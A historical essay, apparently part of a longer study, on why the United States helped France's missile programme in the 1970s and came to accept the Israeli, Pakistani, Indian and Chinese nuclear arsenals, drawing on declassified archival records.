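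In December 1969, the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. The ministry wanted ways to improve reliability, materials for re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere) and a guidance system that takes its bearings from the stars. The Pentagon took a month to tell the White House, a delay that appalled Sonnenfeldt.

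Pompidou, who had succeeded de Gaulle, met Nixon in Washington on 24 February 1970. According to a summary in the University of Maryland's *French Nuclear History*, Nixon said that the two allies should find grounds for cooperation even though France wanted to stay independent of NATO. Pompidou admitted that France's nuclear force was weak and that its missiles might not reach their targets. He stopped short of asking for help, and Nixon said that future talks could include nuclear matters. By mid-March Kissinger was telling the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to follow "the President's decision to be forthcoming".

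The Wilson Center list contains no new intelligence estimate of the French programme for these months. Most of the papers are about relations with Paris, which suggests that the change of US president mattered more than any discovery about the programme. But France also had a new president, who was less difficult to work with, and that could also explain why help became possible in 1970.

It took another year to settle what the help would be. An interagency review set out options ranging from no missile aid to a gradual move into sensitive areas. Sonnenfeldt complained that it did not adequately explain why the United States should help at all. He wanted to know, for example, whether the aim was to raise the French to the British level, lower the British to the French level, or bring both somewhere in between.

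By March 1971, Sonnenfeldt and Kissinger agreed that doing nothing would look like a rebuff, since Nixon had told Pompidou that he wanted to cooperate and American officials had started the missile talks. Nixon approved what Kissinger called "minimal aid", limited to existing French missiles. The State and Defense departments were slow to inform the French, so Kissinger ordered them to do it.

The French and Americans agreed on a procedure in June 1971. The French would send summaries of their technical problems, the Americans would reply with advice, and the experts would then meet. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, later described the results in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 31 August 1973. Americans had helped the French to attach missile propellant to its casing and to stop corrosion in high-pressure tanks. They had also helped with the danger of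 an accidental launch and with an unreliable navigation system that could force a submarine to surface, where an enemy could find it.

Some of the American help concerned safety, but much of it made the French missiles more reliable. The French said the help had saved them time and money. Separate talks on nuclear safety began only in June 1972, because the Nixon administration first had to win over the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy.

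### Galley's requests and negative guidance

The limits set in 1971 soon came under pressure. In July 1972 the French defence minister, Michel Debré, visited the United States. State Department officials heard that the French had asked for help with smaller warheads, missile submarines and the next generation of missiles, and that Foster had promised more than he should have. Laird intervened to prevent any change in policy before the American election that November. In March 1973 Nixon authorised more help, including information on protecting missiles from nuclear effects and intelligence on Soviet missile defences.

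Debré's successor, Robert Galley, secretly visited the United States that July and August. He wanted help getting French missiles past Soviet defences, making the trigger of the French warhead smaller and lighter, and moving French nuclear tests underground. On 31 August he told Kissinger that France hoped to have these weapons by 1978 or 1979 instead of 1984, and at lower cost. Jean Blancard, who ran French armaments, pointed out that the 1971 agreement excluded the next generation of missiles, which France was now asking about.

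Galley asked for "negative guidance" on warhead design, which was the proposed way to get around the Atomic Energy Act. Kissinger compared it to a seminar in which the French would set out three possibilities and the Americans would criticise them. He told Galley that none of this required the approval of Congress.

There is little difference between criticising a design and supplying one. If a designer has three options and an expert rejects two, the designer has learned which one to pursue. An expert who only answers questions can save another country years of unsuccessful work, and better questions get more useful answers. Negative guidance would therefore have been most useful to a country that already had a capable programme, as France did. Sonnenfeldt was later more cautious than Kissinger about the legality of such guidance, and told French officials in 1975 that the Act was also an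 obstacle to this indirect help.

A similar problem arose over French materials for re-entry vehicles. The Pentagon had accepted samples, hoping to expose them to an American nuclear test in Nevada, but Ford's guidance of June 1975 ruled out such tests for the French. In September Lodal and Sonnenfeldt nevertheless recommended exposing the samples without telling France, so that the results would exist if a later decision allowed their release. They warned that the French needed only confirmation that the materials were acceptable, and that an enthusiastic Pentagon official might easily give it. Kissinger approved the exposure. According to another instalment of the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, Ford decided the following May to tell President Giscard d'Estaing about the materials test, despite advice to wait.

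### What Kissinger wanted in return

At Reykjavik on 1 June 1973, Nixon offered Pompidou help with no "political price", according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. Kissinger spoke very differently in private that summer. He had proclaimed 1973 the "Year of Europe", an initiative meant to renew transatlantic relations, but the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, saw it as an attempt to weaken the European Community and bring France back into NATO. Kissinger in turn worried that the Community would unite against the United States.

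On 17 August 1973 Henry Kissinger told the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that the French could help Washington to break European unity. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that meeting records him calling the plan "a totally cynical exercise". He wanted to show the French defence minister, Robert Galley, what American help could achieve while giving him only "tidbits". A week earlier, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973), he had talked about making Galley "drool".

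Kissinger also wanted the French force to work. He told Schlesinger that if the French were going to have a deterrent, it should be a good one, and that he wanted them past their main difficulties by 1976 because a failed programme might bring a neutralist government to power in Paris. He told Galley much the same. He had no need to flatter the French in private with American colleagues, so his remarks to Schlesinger are good evidence that the strategic argument was more than a pretext for gaining influence.

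Kissinger controlled the pace of the talks. He accepted Sonnenfeldt's recommendation that no meeting with the French at any level go ahead without White House approval. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) of 5 September, he told Schlesinger to conclude nothing with Galley that month and said it was better to drag the matter out. Foster had already warned that this approach had a weakness, because the French turned even careful hints into commitments.

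Anglo-French rivalry gave Kissinger another source of influence. Both countries wanted more advanced multiple-warhead missiles. He thought the French would be easier to separate from the rest of Europe if they hoped to overtake Britain, but he intended only to "keep them even". He also expected that treating France more like Britain would alarm the British. American officials kept London informed about the safety talks with France, although they had agreed with the French that neither side would tell third parties.

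The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records that when Schlesinger met Galley on 25 September, he proposed joint plans for using supply routes through France in a war, because NATO's ability to deter the Soviet Union depended partly on those routes. Galley doubted that they would be of much use in a conventional war lasting several months.

The October war in the Middle East showed how far American help depended on French diplomacy. Kissinger was furious with the Europeans over their conduct during the war, and Walters told Galley that French policies were removing the political basis for the earlier understandings. By March 1974 the Pentagon was planning to hold off new initiatives and freeze or slow existing programmes. Pompidou and Jobert complained bitterly that Washington was going back on its word. The Soviet threat to both countries was no smaller than it had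 been the previous summer, so it cannot explain the slowdown.

Cooperation recovered after Giscard became president in May 1974. Early in 1975 Ford agreed that the United States should get something in return for its help and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, named cooperation on energy. Kissinger still wanted to provide the help slowly enough to keep control. At a meeting that August, Giscard complained about the pace and asked for more negative guidance. Kissinger blamed Pentagon "footdragging", although he had himself asked Schlesinger in February to spread the help over at least a year.

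The help probably did not give Washington much influence. France did not return to NATO's military structure, and the prospect of more help did not prevent the quarrels of 1973. In March 1976, with the expanded programme under way, the French foreign minister rejected Kissinger's appeal to stop the sale of a nuclear reprocessing plant to Pakistan and called the American campaign "tendentious". French policy might have been less friendly without the help, but the American papers are not enough to establish that. They do show that the hope of influence affected how much help Washington gave and when.

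### Objections and secrecy

Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, flew home with Foster after the first missile talks in Paris in June 1970, then wrote to Kissinger to advise against helping the French ("please don't"). He feared it would damage the strategic arms talks with Moscow and relations with Germany. Sonnenfeldt also saw a conflict with the arms talks, because they were meant to stabilize relations with the Soviet Union and a better French force would complicate Soviet planning.

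Laird was willing to help with reliability but objected to supplying the star-guidance system, because it would make French missiles accurate enough to aim at Soviet weapons as well as cities, and other governments might react badly if they found out. Foster told the French they could not have it. Kissinger was wary of supplying the technology for aiming each warhead on a missile at a separate target. He told Galley that giving it to France would affect relations with Moscow, but that helping France speed up its own work would be less of a problem.

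Secrecy let Nixon and Kissinger avoid some of these objections. The State Department did not know about Galley's visits in July and August 1973. Secrecy also made other allies less likely to ask for similar help, which was probably a major reason for it. The United States had only recently ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and officials at the State Department and the arms control agency took it seriously. But France was already one of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognised, so helping it did not add a new one. Debré and Kissinger also agreed in 1972 that Germany should not have nuclear weapons.

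Private companies could make an exception harder to hide. When IBM learned that a competitor was about to sell France the CDC-7600 computer, it protested that officials had always told it such sales were forbidden. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt therefore advised letting France buy a large computer from whichever company it chose.

In 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, urged Ford to review the whole programme. Kissinger dismissed the request as an attempt by Rumsfeld to protect himself. Ford allowed a review but said his earlier decision had been right. The State Department's historians found no final version of the review.

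### Interviews, documents and closed French files

Ullman had to rely on interviews because the American papers were still secret when his article appeared in 1989. The documents that Burr published in 2011 confirm his main finding, but they trace the start of the cooperation to the French request of December 1969 and Nixon's decision two months later, rather than to 1973. Ullman's sources considered a June 1973 meeting between Kissinger and Jobert decisive, but no record of it has surfaced, and Galley told Kissinger that Jobert was not involved in the new stage of cooperation.

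The American government gave a different date, saying in a 1989 statement that cooperation under the 1961 agreement had resumed in 1972. This may still be consistent with Burr's papers, because a formal exchange can resume after a president has decided to help. But anyone testing the causes of the decision has to start from 1970. Starting from 1973 would lead them to look for explanations in the Year of Europe, which came three years after the decision.

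The interviews and the documents also differ on the quality of the French programme. Ullman's sources considered it highly sophisticated, while Foster told Kissinger in August 1973 that it was the worst in the world. Foster knew the French missiles well, but he made the remark while explaining how much American advice could achieve.

The evidence on negative guidance is less conclusive. Ullman's sources said Americans had provided it. Tertrais also believes Washington used it, and notes that Giscard mentioned the technique in his 1991 memoirs. The documents show that Galley asked for it and that Kissinger was willing to discuss it. At the end of 1974, however, a Pentagon official said the subjects Galley had raised were essentially dormant, and in October 1975 Sonnenfeldt denied that the White House had approved guidance on the warhead trigger.

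Approval could have come later, perhaps under President Carter, when Ullman believed the collaboration was most intense. It is also possible that nobody approved it. Ullman's interviewees admitted that no one really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch once they had permission to talk. In that case, White House files would not contain the answer.

The legal dispute is unresolved for the same reason. Ullman argued that the cooperation had almost certainly broken American law, though he acknowledged that most of it had avoided weapon design and much of the technology was unclassified. The government insisted that all of it had complied with the Atomic Energy Act. An amended agreement in 1985 covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities, and Tertrais writes that it brought the nuclear cooperation into line with the law. He adds that the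 nuclear cooperation later became much more of a two-way exchange, while the missile help seems always to have gone from the United States to France.

Historians have used other French sources to study Pompidou's diplomacy, but without the closed nuclear files they cannot establish why the armaments ministry made its request when it did, whether French designers received negative guidance, or how much time American help saved them. Both sides had reason to exaggerate the time saved, because Foster wanted to show that his advice was useful and the French wanted more of it.

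Opening the files might not reveal every case in which France used American advice. Galley assured Sonnenfeldt in August 1973 that French officials would hide the source of American information and present it as their own conclusions from that year's tests. Some French engineers may therefore have used American advice without knowing it, and their reports would then credit French research.

### The two cases against the candidate conditions

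In both cases Washington helped only after the ally had built a bomb without its permission. Help came almost six years later for Britain and ten years later for France, so failing to prevent the bomb was not enough on its own to bring help. In Britain's case, Sputnik prompted Eisenhower to seek a new law. In France's case, new presidents in Washington and Paris wanted better relations, and Nixon was more willing than Johnson to regard the French force as useful.

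US law affected whether and when the United States could help, as well as the form of the help. Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear technology with France in the 1950s, but the law prevented him, and Britain could not receive weapon designs until Congress changed the law. Nixon had more freedom to help France because the French first asked about missiles, and much of the missile technology fell outside the Atomic Energy Act.

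The British and French cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations. Because the United States eventually helped both countries, they cannot show how often the same conditions existed and it never helped.

| Candidate condition | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention has failed | Yes from 1952, but designs were withheld until 1958 | Yes from 1960, but the decision to help came in 1970 |
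| Shared adversary | Present during refusal and help; more urgent after Sputnik | Present during refusal and help |
| Alliance ties | Close during refusal and help | Treaty ally throughout; outside NATO's military structure when help began |
| Shared intelligence | Formal from 1946, but did not prevent the cut-off | Came with the help, not before it |
| Influence in return | Polaris force assigned to NATO | Kissinger sought it and adjusted the help accordingly; results doubtful |
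| Limited risk of further spread | The 1958 law excluded less advanced allies | Disputed; secrecy reduced the risk of requests from others |
| Domestic law allows help | No for weapon designs until 1958 | Yes for much missile help; no for warhead designs |

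## Archival evidence beyond formal alliances: Israel, Pakistan, India, China and the Soviet Union

Israel, Pakistan and India built nuclear weapons without a defence guarantee like the one Britain and France had through NATO, and China built them while it was an enemy of the United States. The United States opposed all four programmes and later stopped trying to end them. It never gave any of these countries the kind of help with missiles that it gave France, so most of the evidence in this section is about acceptance rather than assistance.

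### Israel and the Nixon–Meir understanding

In late 1960 American intelligence concluded that Israel was secretly building a large reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. President Kennedy wanted proof that the reactor was peaceful. In 1963 he warned that American support for Israel could be in serious danger without reliable information about the reactor. Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, agreed to regular visits by American scientists.

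These visits fell well short of inspections. The team that went to Dimona in July 1969 reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. Team members also blamed their own government for not supporting a real inspection, according to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

In 1968 the Pentagon official Paul Warnke negotiated the sale of F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, and tried to link the sale to Israel signing the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke thought a country introduced a weapon once it had all the parts, while Rabin thought it had to test the weapon or acknowledge it publicly. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing, and each government kept its own definition.

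Burr and Cohen (2014) published government documents from the debate that followed under Nixon. In February 1969 Warnke told the new defence secretary, Laird, that Israel either had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them, and recommended heavy pressure on Israel. Kissinger ordered a secret study in April. The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and halt its weapons programme, but State wanted to start with persuasion and Defense with demands. In July Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that failing to apply pressure would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel".

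Nixon allowed officials to question Rabin but not to use the Phantoms as a threat. Rabin met Packard and the acting secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, on 29 July but gave them no answers. He later proposed leaving the matter to the two countries' leaders. Nixon and Golda Meir, who had succeeded Eshkol, talked alone at the White House on 26 September.

No record of the conversation between Meir and Nixon seems to exist in either country's archives. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a bomb, declare it or make it visible, and that Nixon then ended the pressure. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of that conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange a visit in June.

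The United States had accepted the Israeli bomb in return for secrecy. In a draft that July, Kissinger wrote that public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". If the bomb had become public, Arab governments might have asked Moscow for nuclear protection, and the news would have embarrassed Washington while other countries were deciding whether to sign the treaty.

Prevention had not clearly failed by then. In a July 1969 memorandum that The Washington Times (2009) describes, Kissinger told Nixon that Israel would probably have ten nuclear-armed missiles by the end of 1970. State Department officials thought they could do little short of a showdown. Nixon would not risk one, so the United States never tested whether withholding the jets would have worked.

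Nixon's beliefs are easier to identify as a cause here than in the French case. Senior officials from both the Johnson and Nixon administrations had seen the intelligence and wanted to put pressure on Israel. Nixon had also told officials in February, before the study began, not to press other countries to sign the treaty. But Burr and Cohen acknowledge that exactly when and why he overruled his advisers remains unclear. Johnson's instruction to Warnke also shows that Nixon was not the first president to protect Israel from pressure.

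The United States and Israel shared an adversary before Washington came to accept an Israeli bomb. The Soviet Union had been arming Egypt since the 1950s, but Kennedy still pressed Israel about Dimona, and in 1969 the Pentagon was unwilling to accept an Israeli bomb. American acceptance continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2009 the Washington Times still described an American "shield" for Israel's nuclear programme.

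### Pakistan before, during and after the Afghan war

Pakistan is a better test of the shared-adversary explanation than Israel because the common enemy arrived and left on known dates. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and completed their withdrawal in February 1989.

In 1979 the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan after discovering that the country was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. It acted under the Symington amendment, a 1976 law that barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they started enrichment programmes. According to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role* (2021), American officials also discussed the "brutal" possibility that another country might destroy the Pakistani plants.

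Washington began to lower its aims on Pakistan's nuclear programme before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* includes a State Department cable from June 1979, which said that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear technology to South Asia had "reached a dead end". Officials no longer thought they could reverse Pakistan's enrichment programme. By September they were discussing a "no-test/no-transfer" policy, under which Pakistan would not explode a device or pass the technology to others. They disagreed about whether to offer F-16 fighter jets in return. European aid donors showed little interest in joint pressure.

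After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for sending arms to the resistance. In January 1980 Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress agreed on a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment, and military and economic aid resumed on a much larger scale. The aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

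Reagan gave Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, a longer list of limits in December 1982. Zia was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess nuclear fuel outside them, according to the National Security Archive. In September 1984 Reagan added a ceiling of 5 per cent on uranium enrichment, a level suitable for power reactors but too low for weapons.

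Documents in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) show that officials struggled to attach a penalty to this 5 per cent ceiling. They saw a "stark choice" between acquiescing in the programme and ending the security relationship. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to tell Zia explicitly that aid would end if Pakistan exceeded the limit, but Reagan's letter only implied this. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and did not mention the limit.

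By 1987 American officials had information that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. That July, customs agents arrested a Pakistani, Arshad Pervez, for trying to buy steel suited to enrichment equipment. The Solarz amendment of 1985 required the president to cut off aid over this kind of smuggling, and Adelman wanted to use it. The State Department feared that a cut-off would weaken Reagan in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. Pakistan avoided the cut-off, but sources differ on how. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) says that Reagan refused to invoke the law, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn says that he invoked it and immediately waived it.

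The Pressler amendment, also of 1985, made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan gave that certification for the rest of his term. George H. W. Bush continued to give it until October 1990, when he concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. He then cut off the aid.

The cut-off came 20 months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. The timing alone does not show that the end of the war caused it, because Pakistan's programme had continued to advance and Bush had certified Pakistan once since the withdrawal. The Wilson Center papers are better evidence. They show that during the war, officials feared a truthful account from Pakistan would make certification impossible. Officials had a strong reason to give Pakistan the benefit of the doubt while the war lasted, and much less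 afterwards.

Even during the war, the United States opposed the programme through export controls while its aid policy accepted it. Mother Jones (2007) described a book in which the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark contend that the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon allowed the programme to stay on track. But American officials also persuaded other suppliers to refuse Pakistan sensitive equipment, hoping to delay the programme. The two policies could conflict. Journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned Pakistan before customs agents could arrest one of Pervez's associates, who slipped out of the country. A senior department official did tell Zia that the department had alerted his government to an urgent issue, but the released papers do not make clear what the alert contained.

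Much the same sequence followed in the next decade. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Washington imposed more sanctions. President George W. Bush waived them less than two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

### Geopolitical exceptions or a retreat to new limits

*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that the United States tried to stop three friendly countries, Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to stop further steps such as testing and weaponization (turning a nuclear device into a usable weapon). Many scholars instead treat the three countries as exceptions that Washington made to its nonproliferation policy because other interests mattered more.

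Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, looked at the informal deals themselves. According to a review of the book, Washington turned a "blind eye" as long as these countries did not test, because a test would openly damage its nonproliferation policy and embarrass the administration.

On the exceptions view, American pressure should have eased when Washington needed a country's help, whereas on Rabinowitz and Miller's view, Washington should have kept defending its remaining limits even when that harmed its other interests. Pakistan provides some evidence for each. Six months before the Afghan war gave them a reason to make an exception, American officials had already decided to concentrate on preventing a nuclear test, which supports Rabinowitz and Miller. But Reagan told Zia that enrichment above 5 per cent would be as serious as the other forbidden steps, and American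 aid continued after Pakistan enriched uranium far above that level, which supports the exceptions view.

The limit on testing may have lasted longer because a test is much harder to overlook. Only intelligence agencies knew how far Kahuta had enriched its uranium, and officials could keep that from the public. Earthquake monitors around the world would have detected a test, and Congress would have insisted on ending aid. Israel's promise also concerned what other countries could see.

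Even a test can leave room for doubt. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that it probably had another cause, but many specialists still suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help.

Bell et al. (2023) count the deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals opaque among the successes of American policy. It is uncertain how much of this restraint Washington caused. Israel had its own reasons to avoid provoking its neighbours by revealing its bomb. In May 1998 President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and aircraft if it did not respond to India's nuclear tests with its own, but Pakistan tested anyway.

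Taiwan and South Korea each faced a communist adversary that the United States also opposed, yet Washington made both give up their nuclear weapons programmes. Taliaferro's *Defending Frenemies* examines them together with Israel and Pakistan, as cases in which the United States used both inducements and coercion. Taiwan and South Korea depended on American protection and could not easily replace it, but during the Afghan war Washington needed Pakistan's cooperation at least as much as Pakistan needed American aid. A shared adversary can therefore strengthen either side's bargaining position, depending on which side needs the other more.

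### India's return to nuclear trade

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how nuclear exporters responded with shared rules and a forum that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 1978 American law then placed restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that, like India, did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection.

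Washington imposed sanctions after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Over the next two years, American negotiators asked India to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, stop producing material for bombs, limit its missiles and tighten its export controls. India agreed to tighter export controls and kept to a voluntary pause in testing, but it did not sign the treaty. In September 2001, President Bush waived the remaining sanctions imposed over the tests, for both India and Pakistan.

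In July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would seek to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under international inspection, continue its pause in nuclear testing and follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. Congress changed American law in 2006. The group exempted India from its main restriction in September 2008, and Congress approved the final agreement a few weeks later.

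India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, on the civilian list and kept the other eight, along with its weapons, exempt from inspection. The agreement covered no military help, but critics argued that imported fuel for power stations would let India use more of its own scarce uranium for bombs. Supporters answered that India would have put its weapons first in any case. If the critics were right, the agreement indirectly assisted the arsenal.

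Many American supporters of the agreement wanted a strong India to balance China. India's prime minister had already cited the threat from China when he explained the 1998 tests to Clinton. Clinton was then trying to improve relations with Beijing, and he and the Chinese president jointly criticised the Indian and Pakistani tests. American concern about China grew later, so it fits the timing of the policy change better than India's fear of China, which existed well before the change.

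One argument for the agreement did not depend on China. Miller and Scheinman had argued in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that these three countries were unlikely to disarm and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so governments should involve them more fully in the system of controls around it. But Bush did not offer Pakistan the same terms. Strategic preference may explain this, as may the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India and the United States still worry about China, so this case cannot show whether acceptance would continue without a shared adversary.

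Strategic interests may not fully explain why Washington judged these programmes differently. In a roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Sarkar asked whether there was a "North-South dimension". She observed that the Chinese and Indian tests had made American officials far more afraid of further proliferation than the British and French tests or Israel's capability had. Political alignment could explain much of the contrast, since China was a communist adversary and India was not an ally, but that doesn't rule out prejudice.

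### The United States and China's arsenal

Kennedy considered using force to stop the Chinese programme. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help limit it or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage.

A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. On 15 September Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, though they were still willing to discuss joint action with Moscow. The Soviet ambassador was not interested. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

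Washington thus gave up on using force to stop China's nuclear programme even though the two countries shared no adversary. They had fought each other in Korea a decade earlier and were still enemies. As in the bargaining models, the benefit of an attack looked too small to justify it. Some American opposition continued after the test. Washington kept its trade embargo and in 1967 announced a missile defence against China.

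By 1969 the United States was discouraging an attack on China's nuclear installations, which it had once considered attacking itself. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on those installations. Nixon told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests. In September Richardson said publicly that a major escalation of the conflict would deeply concern the United States.

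Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in July 1971. That December, during the India-Pakistan war, he offered China's representative at the United Nations information on Soviet military deployments. He gave Chinese leaders a detailed briefing on Soviet forces during Nixon's visit in February 1972. In return, the Nixon administration hoped China would act as a counterweight to Moscow and help end the Vietnam War.

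This intelligence helped China defend itself without improving its warheads or missiles. Kissinger came closer to nuclear assistance in Beijing in November 1973, when he offered a fast communications link to warn China of a Soviet missile attack. The warning could have given Chinese commanders time to protect or launch their own missiles. China did not take up the offer.

The United States later gained intelligence on Soviet missile tests that it could not easily get elsewhere. The Iranian revolution of 1979 had closed American listening posts that followed these tests. American and Chinese intelligence services then set up replacements in western China, with American equipment and Chinese staff, and shared the results.

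The new relationship also made Washington more reluctant to press China about its nuclear help to other countries. By the time Brown met Deng in January 1980, China and Pakistan had developed what the Wilson Center calls a special nuclear relationship. Deng claimed to oppose Pakistan's programme, then advised the Americans not to mention it to the Pakistanis. Brown was already planning to set the subject aside.

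The United States halted arms sales to China after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the Soviet Union collapsed two years later. American military cooperation with China largely ended, but the United States did not revive the idea of destroying China's arsenal.

Washington has not fully accepted the purpose of China's arsenal, however. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, write that it repeatedly refuses to accept mutual vulnerability with China, in which each side knows the other could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government can give up trying to remove a rival's weapons and still build defences and precise strike forces that make those weapons less useful.

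### Soviet help to China and its withdrawal

China owed much of its early nuclear progress to the Soviet Union, its treaty ally since 1950. Soviet specialists trained Chinese scientists, supplied a research reactor and helped with uranium processing and an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In October 1957 Moscow promised a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making one. Khrushchev wanted the support of the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, within the communist movement, where Khrushchev's criticism of Stalin had caused turmoil.

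The two allies soon argued about control. In 1958 Moscow proposed a joint submarine fleet and a jointly owned radio station on the Chinese coast for communicating with Soviet submarines. Mao took the proposals as an attempt to dominate China. In August he ordered the shelling of islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, which risked a war with the United States that could have drawn in the Soviet Union. Mao's casual remarks about surviving a nuclear war also alarmed Khrushchev.

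On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China in a letter that it would not deliver the sample bomb for the time being, citing its talks with the United States and Britain about a test ban. Chinese officials named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter. In the summer of 1960 the Soviet Union recalled more than a thousand specialists from China, many of whom took their plans with them.

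The alliance treaty remained in force until 1980, and both governments still regarded the United States as an adversary when Moscow stopped helping China's nuclear programme. But they no longer agreed on how to deal with Washington. Khrushchev wanted to reduce tension, which Mao saw as giving in. A Chinese bomb now meant a greater risk of unwanted war for Moscow and less influence in Beijing. By 1969 Soviet officials were hinting that they might attack the programme.

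The Soviet Union withdrew its help too late to prevent a Chinese bomb, because Chinese engineers had already learned enough to finish the Lanzhou plant themselves. The plant produced the uranium for the 1964 test.

### The timing of shared adversaries

| Case | Was there a shared adversary before the change? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Israel: acceptance in 1969 | Yes, but also during the earlier pressure | Acceptance outlasted the Soviet Union |
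| Pakistan: aid resumed in 1981 | Yes, though Washington had lowered its aims before the Afghan war | Aid ended in 1990, after Soviet troops had left |
| India: civil nuclear agreement, 2005–2008 | Yes, though American concern about China had grown since 1998 | China is still a shared concern |
| China: United States rejects an attack in 1964 | No | The United States never revived the plan |
| China: United States shares intelligence from 1971 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Military cooperation largely ended after 1989 |
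| China: Soviet Union stops nuclear help, 1959–1960 | Yes, the United States, both before and after | Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969 |

A shared adversary seems to matter more for continuing aid than for continuing acceptance. Aid to Pakistan required a presidential certificate each year, so a president could end it by declining to sign. The United States could have reversed its acceptance of China's bomb only by attacking a nuclear power. Acceptance can therefore outlast its original reason because reversing it is dangerous.

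Israel fits this explanation less well. In the 1990s Washington could have resumed pressure on Israel without going to war, and its large arms sales still gave it leverage. It chose not to, so the habits of a close relationship, domestic politics or a continuing strategic interest must also have influenced the decision.

### Permissive action links and nuclear safety

The United States began fitting permissive action links to its own nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It also had some interest in the Soviet Union using these locks, because the theft of a Soviet weapon or an accident with one could start a war that neither government wanted.

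The Kennedy administration made the idea of the locks known to the Soviet Union. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, and American scientists reportedly discussed them with Soviet colleagues. Soviet engineers could learn from this what such a lock should do and that it was practical, without receiving the design of an American lock or access to an American weapon.

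The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with cases in which it did not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises his explanation, which is mainly in terms of the technology's complexity and trust. A government can share a simple measure by describing its principle and leaving the other side's engineers to work out the rest, but for a complex measure, specialists from the two countries have to work together.

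That cooperation exposes secrets on both sides. An engineer who advises on a lock built into a warhead's electronics needs to know how the warhead works. The recipient may worry that the adviser is looking for weaknesses or has added a way to disable the weapon. The adviser's government may worry that it will teach the recipient how to defeat the same lock on its own weapons, or how to build better weapons. Specialists who have dealt with each other for years are more likely to know what they can discuss safely.

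Ding's cases from the 1990s differ in the way this argument would predict. American and Russian weapons laboratories began exchanging visits soon after the Soviet collapse, and the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in 1994. They later cooperated extensively on protecting Russian weapons and nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories cooperated less and for a shorter time. Their exchanges stopped at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States did not share its advanced locks with China.

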